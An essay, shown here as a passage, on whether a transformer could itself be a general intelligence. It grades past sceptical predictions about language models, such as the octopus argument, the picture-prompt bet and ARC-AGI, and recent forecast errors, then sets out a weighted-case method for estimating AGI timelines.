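Suppose a future system meets every definition of AGI and consists of a transformer, a store of notes, a place to run code and a proof checker. Two people could agree on what each part does and who made it but still disagree about whether the transformer "is" the general intelligence, and no experiment could settle the question. The same is true of whether a hybrid model, in which one layer in eight uses attention, is an improved GPT or a different architecture.

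*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) argues that no single advance in architecture can produce AGI, because general intelligence also has evolutionary, legal and economic requirements. Some of these are collective, such as institutions and the passing of knowledge between generations. But people depend on these things too, and we still call an individual person generally intelligent. By that standard, depending on a society would not make a transformer only one part of a general intelligence.

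The dispute is factual when the two sides make different predictions. Someone who thinks a transformer is a route to AGI should expect added components to matter less as models improve, because the model will do the work itself or write whatever tool it needs. Someone who thinks a transformer can only be one part of an AGI should expect it to keep lacking at least one essential ability until engineers or another learning system supply it.

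So far, the model has taken over several jobs that used to be done outside it. A later version of Berman's system scored 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 with an elaborate search built around xAI's Grok 4, and general-purpose models now score over 90%. AgentDiscover's model runs its own search, and Rodionov's agents wrote their own simulators. Reinforcement learning helps explain the trend, because it uses checkers during training to improve what the model can do later without them. A checker used only in training is not part of the finished model.

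All these examples come from tasks where a program can at least partly check the result. Examples from tasks without such a check, such as choosing which scientific question to pursue, would give the component view much more support. Suppose that strong models kept choosing badly even after extensive training on expert judgements, but chose well when a separately trained system of a different design scored their options. If no transformer could learn to do that system's job from the same data, the transformer really would be only one part of a general intelligence.

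## How well have people predicted these limits, and what should a forecast assume now?

GPT-3's release in the summer of 2020 started an argument about what models of its kind would never be able to do. Some people made claims specific enough to check against what happened later.

### What Chalmers and Byrnes expected

Chalmers, one of nine contributors to *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, 2020), thought GPT-3 suggested "a potential mindless path" to AGI. GPT-3 was trained only to analyse the statistics of language, but he thought that doing this really well takes some general intelligence, and he saw hints of it in the model. He expected language models to have principled limits, for example in perception and action, but thought coupling them to other mechanisms might overcome these limits. He wrote that human-level AGI was "probably decades away".

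Chalmers was right that a model trained only on text couldn't see or act. Developers fixed this more simply than he suggested, mostly by training the same kind of network on images as well. By 2026, general-purpose models could direct robots. It is too early to judge his estimate of decades.

Byrnes was more doubtful, but so unsure of his view that he almost deleted his 2020 essay instead of posting it. He argued that people understand things by searching for an explanation that fits, as when someone stares at a photograph until a camouflaged animal appears. A transformer might learn to imitate this search, but only for as many steps as it has layers, so Byrnes expected that it couldn't think longer about a harder problem. He also expected it to need far more examples than a person to learn a new concept, and to get no more than a step or two beyond the ideas in its training data.

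A reader replied that GPT-3 sometimes answered a question correctly after talking it through. Byrnes agreed that this helped to some extent, but thought the model would use up many of its layers rereading an idea before it could build on that idea. He thought inventing a gadget might take 500 insights, each depending on earlier ones, and that these insights would have to be stored in the model's weights.

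The limit on thinking time turned out not to apply to transformers that write out their reasoning. The proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up also took far more than two new steps, although the agents that found it were extending a strategy people had published. Byrnes's doubts about lasting new concepts have held up better, since a model with fixed weights still depends on notes to keep what it learns on a job. He was also right that GPT-3's lack of vision and a reward signal wasn't fundamental, and that OpenAI simply hadn't added them yet. In 2023 he added a notice to the essay warning readers not to assume that he still agreed with most of it.

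### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020) made the stronger claim in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, however much text it sees. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker wants to achieve with it, which is always something outside language.

Their best-known example is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English, but it learns to predict how the person on one island will reply to the person on the other. It then cuts the cable and sends the replies itself. Its small talk is convincing, but when the person at the other end is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the word "stick" with an actual stick. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same problem, one of its answers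 was to place the sticks over your head.

Bender and Koller also asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". None of its five attempts was right, and they argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text prediction. This prediction was wrong. GPT-3 was such a model, and in May 2020, before Bender and Koller presented their paper that July, OpenAI reported that it could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly and three-digit numbers about 80% of the time after seeing some examples. Very few of the three-digit test problems appeared in its training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

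The prediction about the bear is harder to score. A modern chatbot gives sensible advice about bears, but it has learned from much of the internet and usually from pictures too, whereas the octopus had only the messages on one cable. Bender and Koller also excluded models that learn from anything beyond the form of language. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that their argument therefore supports no strong prediction about models trained mainly, but not only, on text prediction, which include nearly every leading model of 2026.

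In one place, they interpreted their theory in a way that could fit almost any result. They accepted that it would seem to be contradicted if a model trained on separate texts in each language, with no paired translations, learned to translate accurately. But they suggested concluding, in that case, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be right about understanding, but then the theory can't be used to predict what models will be able to do.

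### A bet on five pictures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would learn to follow complicated instructions for pictures within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, was likely to put the lipstick on the astronaut if someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Vitor thought the problem required a real internal model of the world and that solving it fully would be as hard as building AGI.

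Alexander (2025) gives the terms of the bet in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. A model could make ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

| Date | Best result | Who marked it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | 1 of 5 | A team of professional raters |
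| January 2024 | 2 of 5 | The head of the same team |
| December 2024 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Branwen |

Alexander won his bet, but progress was slower than he had expected. In 2022 he thought a few months of research would be enough, and that September he announced victory after judging that Google's Imagen had got three prompts right. The professional raters accepted only one. Prediction market users were also too optimistic, giving him a 62% chance of winning by the end of 2023.

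DALL-E 2, which failed, was a diffusion model, meaning that it started with random noise and gradually turned it into a picture. GPT-4o, which got all five prompts right, has a more GPT-like design. It generates images within the language model, as a sequence, much as it writes text. But the new design can't have been the only reason for the improvement, because a later version of Imagen, which is also a diffusion model, got three prompts right in December 2024.

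Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), accepted that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered this kind of task. The five prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times. Alexander also found a harder prompt that GPT-4o got wrong.

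Marcus predicted that simple prompts would still make AI fail at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs". The forecast could come true even if this explanation is false, since poor training might be the cause of any remaining failures. In 2025, Marcus found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. To make the forecast easy to score, he and a critic could agree now on how long someone may search and what counts as a clear failure.

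### The fall of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles, in 2019. GPT-3 scored 0% on them in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024 despite far more training. Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize that June because they thought progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within the contest's cost limit, and 88% when it used far more computation.

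ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles of the same kind, came out in March 2025, when the leading models scored below 10%. In July, Marcus cited these results as further evidence that models couldn't combine parts into wholes. By December 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%. Language models took about five years to do well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and less than two to do well on ARC-AGI-2.

Chollet was largely right that more text prediction alone wouldn't be enough. But the new idea that raised the scores was to train models to reason before they answer, and as far as outsiders can tell, this did not require replacing the transformer.

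### Were the sceptics wrong?

| Prediction | Year | Result | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pure language model can add three and five | 2020 | Wrong | A larger model and more text |
| Language models have principled limits in perception and action | 2020 | Right about models trained only on text | Training on images and other data |
| A transformer can't think longer about harder problems | 2020 | Right about a single pass, wrong about transformers in general | Written reasoning, and training to use it |
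| AI won't follow complicated picture prompts by 2025 | 2022 | Wrong for the agreed prompts | Better image models, including a GPT-like one |
| More text prediction won't solve the grid puzzles | By 2024 | Mostly right | Training to reason |
| Picture prompts will still be easy to get wrong at the end of 2027 | 2025 | Open | – |

Sceptics were more accurate when they identified something a particular training recipe lacked than when they concluded that supplying it would take a different architecture. In most of these cases, developers kept the transformer and changed its data or training.

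Knowing that the current recipe is inadequate therefore does little to help predict when AGI will arrive, unless we also know how long it will take to improve the recipe. Chollet was right about text prediction for five years, but a forecast in mid-2024 that the puzzles would stay unsolved for another five years would have been proved wrong within months.

These cases may make missing abilities look easier to add than they are. We can say when a limit was overcome only after it happens, and people tend to remember the predictions that failed most clearly. The abilities still in dispute, such as choosing a fruitful research question, are also harder to test and so harder to train, which makes past success with puzzles only a rough guide to how long they will take.

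### Optimists who missed their dates

Forecasts of human-level AI were failing long before GPTs existed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists more recent failures. Elon Musk forecast AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code. By August 2026 the site had settled five of its twelve forecasts and marked only one correct, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

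The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often optimists are right. Its grading can also mix up what AI can do with what happens to jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The site marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase refutes the advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't settle whether software can read scans better, since hospitals may need radiologists for other reasons. The difference matters if AGI is defined economically, because a system may be able to do a job years before it replaces anyone.

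### Eighteen months of underestimates

More recent forecasts have instead mostly underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
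| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
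| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who heard them promise a result in six months and expected it in six to eighteen months would have predicted well.

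Todd traces part of the error to how test scores rise. On many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, because each step roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. If forecasters see a gain of two points and expect two more, their forecasts will be far too low.

Todd was partly assessing his own forecasts, and he measured progress mainly with tests that have clear answers. He and most other forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have a large effect on economic output or employment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also describes a benchmark on which forecasters expected too much progress, but according to the article, the error was small enough to give them little reason to change their views.

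The errors are also about the speed of progress, so they aren't direct evidence about which architecture AGI needs. Someone could have predicted every number in the table and still believed that transformers will never choose good research questions. But the table is evidence against forecasts that put AGI far away mainly because they assumed slow progress on tests like these.

Even the boldest detailed forecast was not far off. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. They helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own forecast. Todd's range of 70–90% comes from the same group, the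 AI Futures Project, so it isn't an independent check.

### What people expect now

Sceptics most often cite a survey by AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies.

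The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* makes the finding sound narrower than it was, because the survey question covered all current approaches, not only language models. The question also asked about scaling up those approaches, not adding to them. A researcher who thinks a transformer needs only a better memory would therefore answer "unlikely", as would one who thinks transformers are useless for AGI. The survey shows widespread doubt that scaling up the approaches of early 2025 would lead to AGI, but it gave no date and doesn't show how many respondents thought AGI needed a new architecture.

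Forecasts with dates vary widely, partly because they concern different events.

| Who and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median expert), 2047 (median superforecaster) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | 2027 |
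| Dwarkesh Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

The panel's dates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* assume that the event happens this century, which makes them earlier than an ordinary forecast would be. For example, someone who gives a 20% chance that it won't happen by 2100, and a median of 2050 if it does, gives an overall chance of 40% (0.80 × 0.50) that it happens by 2050. On the other hand, the event is very demanding, because one occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay it. The panel also answered months before the mathematical results of the autumn.

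Those results changed Patel's mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. But Erdil, a researcher in a debate that Patel published two weeks later, is less sure, and gives about a 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029.

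In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain the AI Futures Project's date. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. The forecasters calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of *AI 2027*. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate from METR, which would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development.

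Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation now sees an "invention gap" in the leading models, meaning that they lack an ability. That claim leaves open when AGI will arrive and whether a transformer could acquire the ability.

### Building the doubt into a forecast

Someone who isn't sure what AGI requires doesn't have to pick one answer before making a forecast. They can list the possibilities, decide how likely each one is, and estimate the chance of AGI by some date in each case. The overall chance is

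$$P(\text{AGI by the date})=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

where w_i is the probability that case i is true and p_i is the chance of success by the date if it is. The cases must not overlap, and the weights must add up to 1. The forecaster also has to choose one definition of AGI and keep to it. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

| What AGI requires | Weight | Chance of AGI by the date | Product |
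|---|---|---|---|
| The present recipe, made larger | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| A transformer with some addition, such as a new kind of training or memory | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.225 |
| A new architecture | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| Total | 1.00 | | About 0.50 |

The chance in the top row is below 1 because even a recipe that works could arrive late, for example if money runs short or governments restrict training.

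Now suppose the forecaster reads the case against scaling and becomes much more sceptical. The weight on the present recipe falls from 0.30 to 0.10, while the other two rise to 0.55 and 0.35:

$$0.10\times0.80+0.55\times0.50+0.35\times0.15\approx0.41$$

The forecaster now thinks the present recipe is only a third as likely to be enough as before, but the forecast has dropped by less than 10 points because the 0.20 of weight taken from that case moved to cases where AGI could still arrive in time. Half of it went to a case with a 50% chance of success and half to one with a 15% chance, an average of 32.5%, compared with 80% if the present recipe is enough. The forecast therefore falls by 0.20 × (0.80 − 0.325), or 9.5 points.

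Someone certain that the present recipe will fail would still forecast 37.5%, after removing the case where it succeeds and sharing its weight between the others in proportion. The forecast would fall to 15% only if they were sure that AGI needs a new architecture.

The forecast depends about as much on how quickly a missing addition can be found as on the route. With the original weights, cutting the chance of success when an addition is missing from 0.50 to 0.25 lowers the forecast from 50% to 39%, slightly more than the change of weights did. It took about five years to find a recipe that worked for the grid puzzles and three for the picture prompts, so a forecast for 2028 should assume a much lower chance of finding an unknown addition in time than a forecast for 2035.

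The cases can also affect each other. If GPT-type models become good at AI research without being generally intelligent, they could help people find the new architecture. Raising the chance of success in the case that needs a new architecture from 0.15 to 0.35 would add five percentage points to the original forecast. Someone who thinks transformers are the wrong design for AGI may therefore still have reason to expect AGI soon.

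The same numbers can show how to change one's mind if the date passes without AGI. Failure counts most against the present recipe, since that was the case where success was most likely. For each case, we multiply the original weight by the chance of failure, then divide by the total:

| What AGI requires | Weight before | Weight × chance of failure | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present recipe, made larger | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.12 |
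| A transformer with some addition | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| A new architecture | 0.25 | 0.213 | 0.43 |

This calculation gives the same result whatever caused the failure. If governments had halted large training runs a year before the date, the absence of AGI would be weak evidence about transformers, and the weights should hardly change. Forecasters who care about the architecture should therefore record in advance both the date and how much training they expect to take place.
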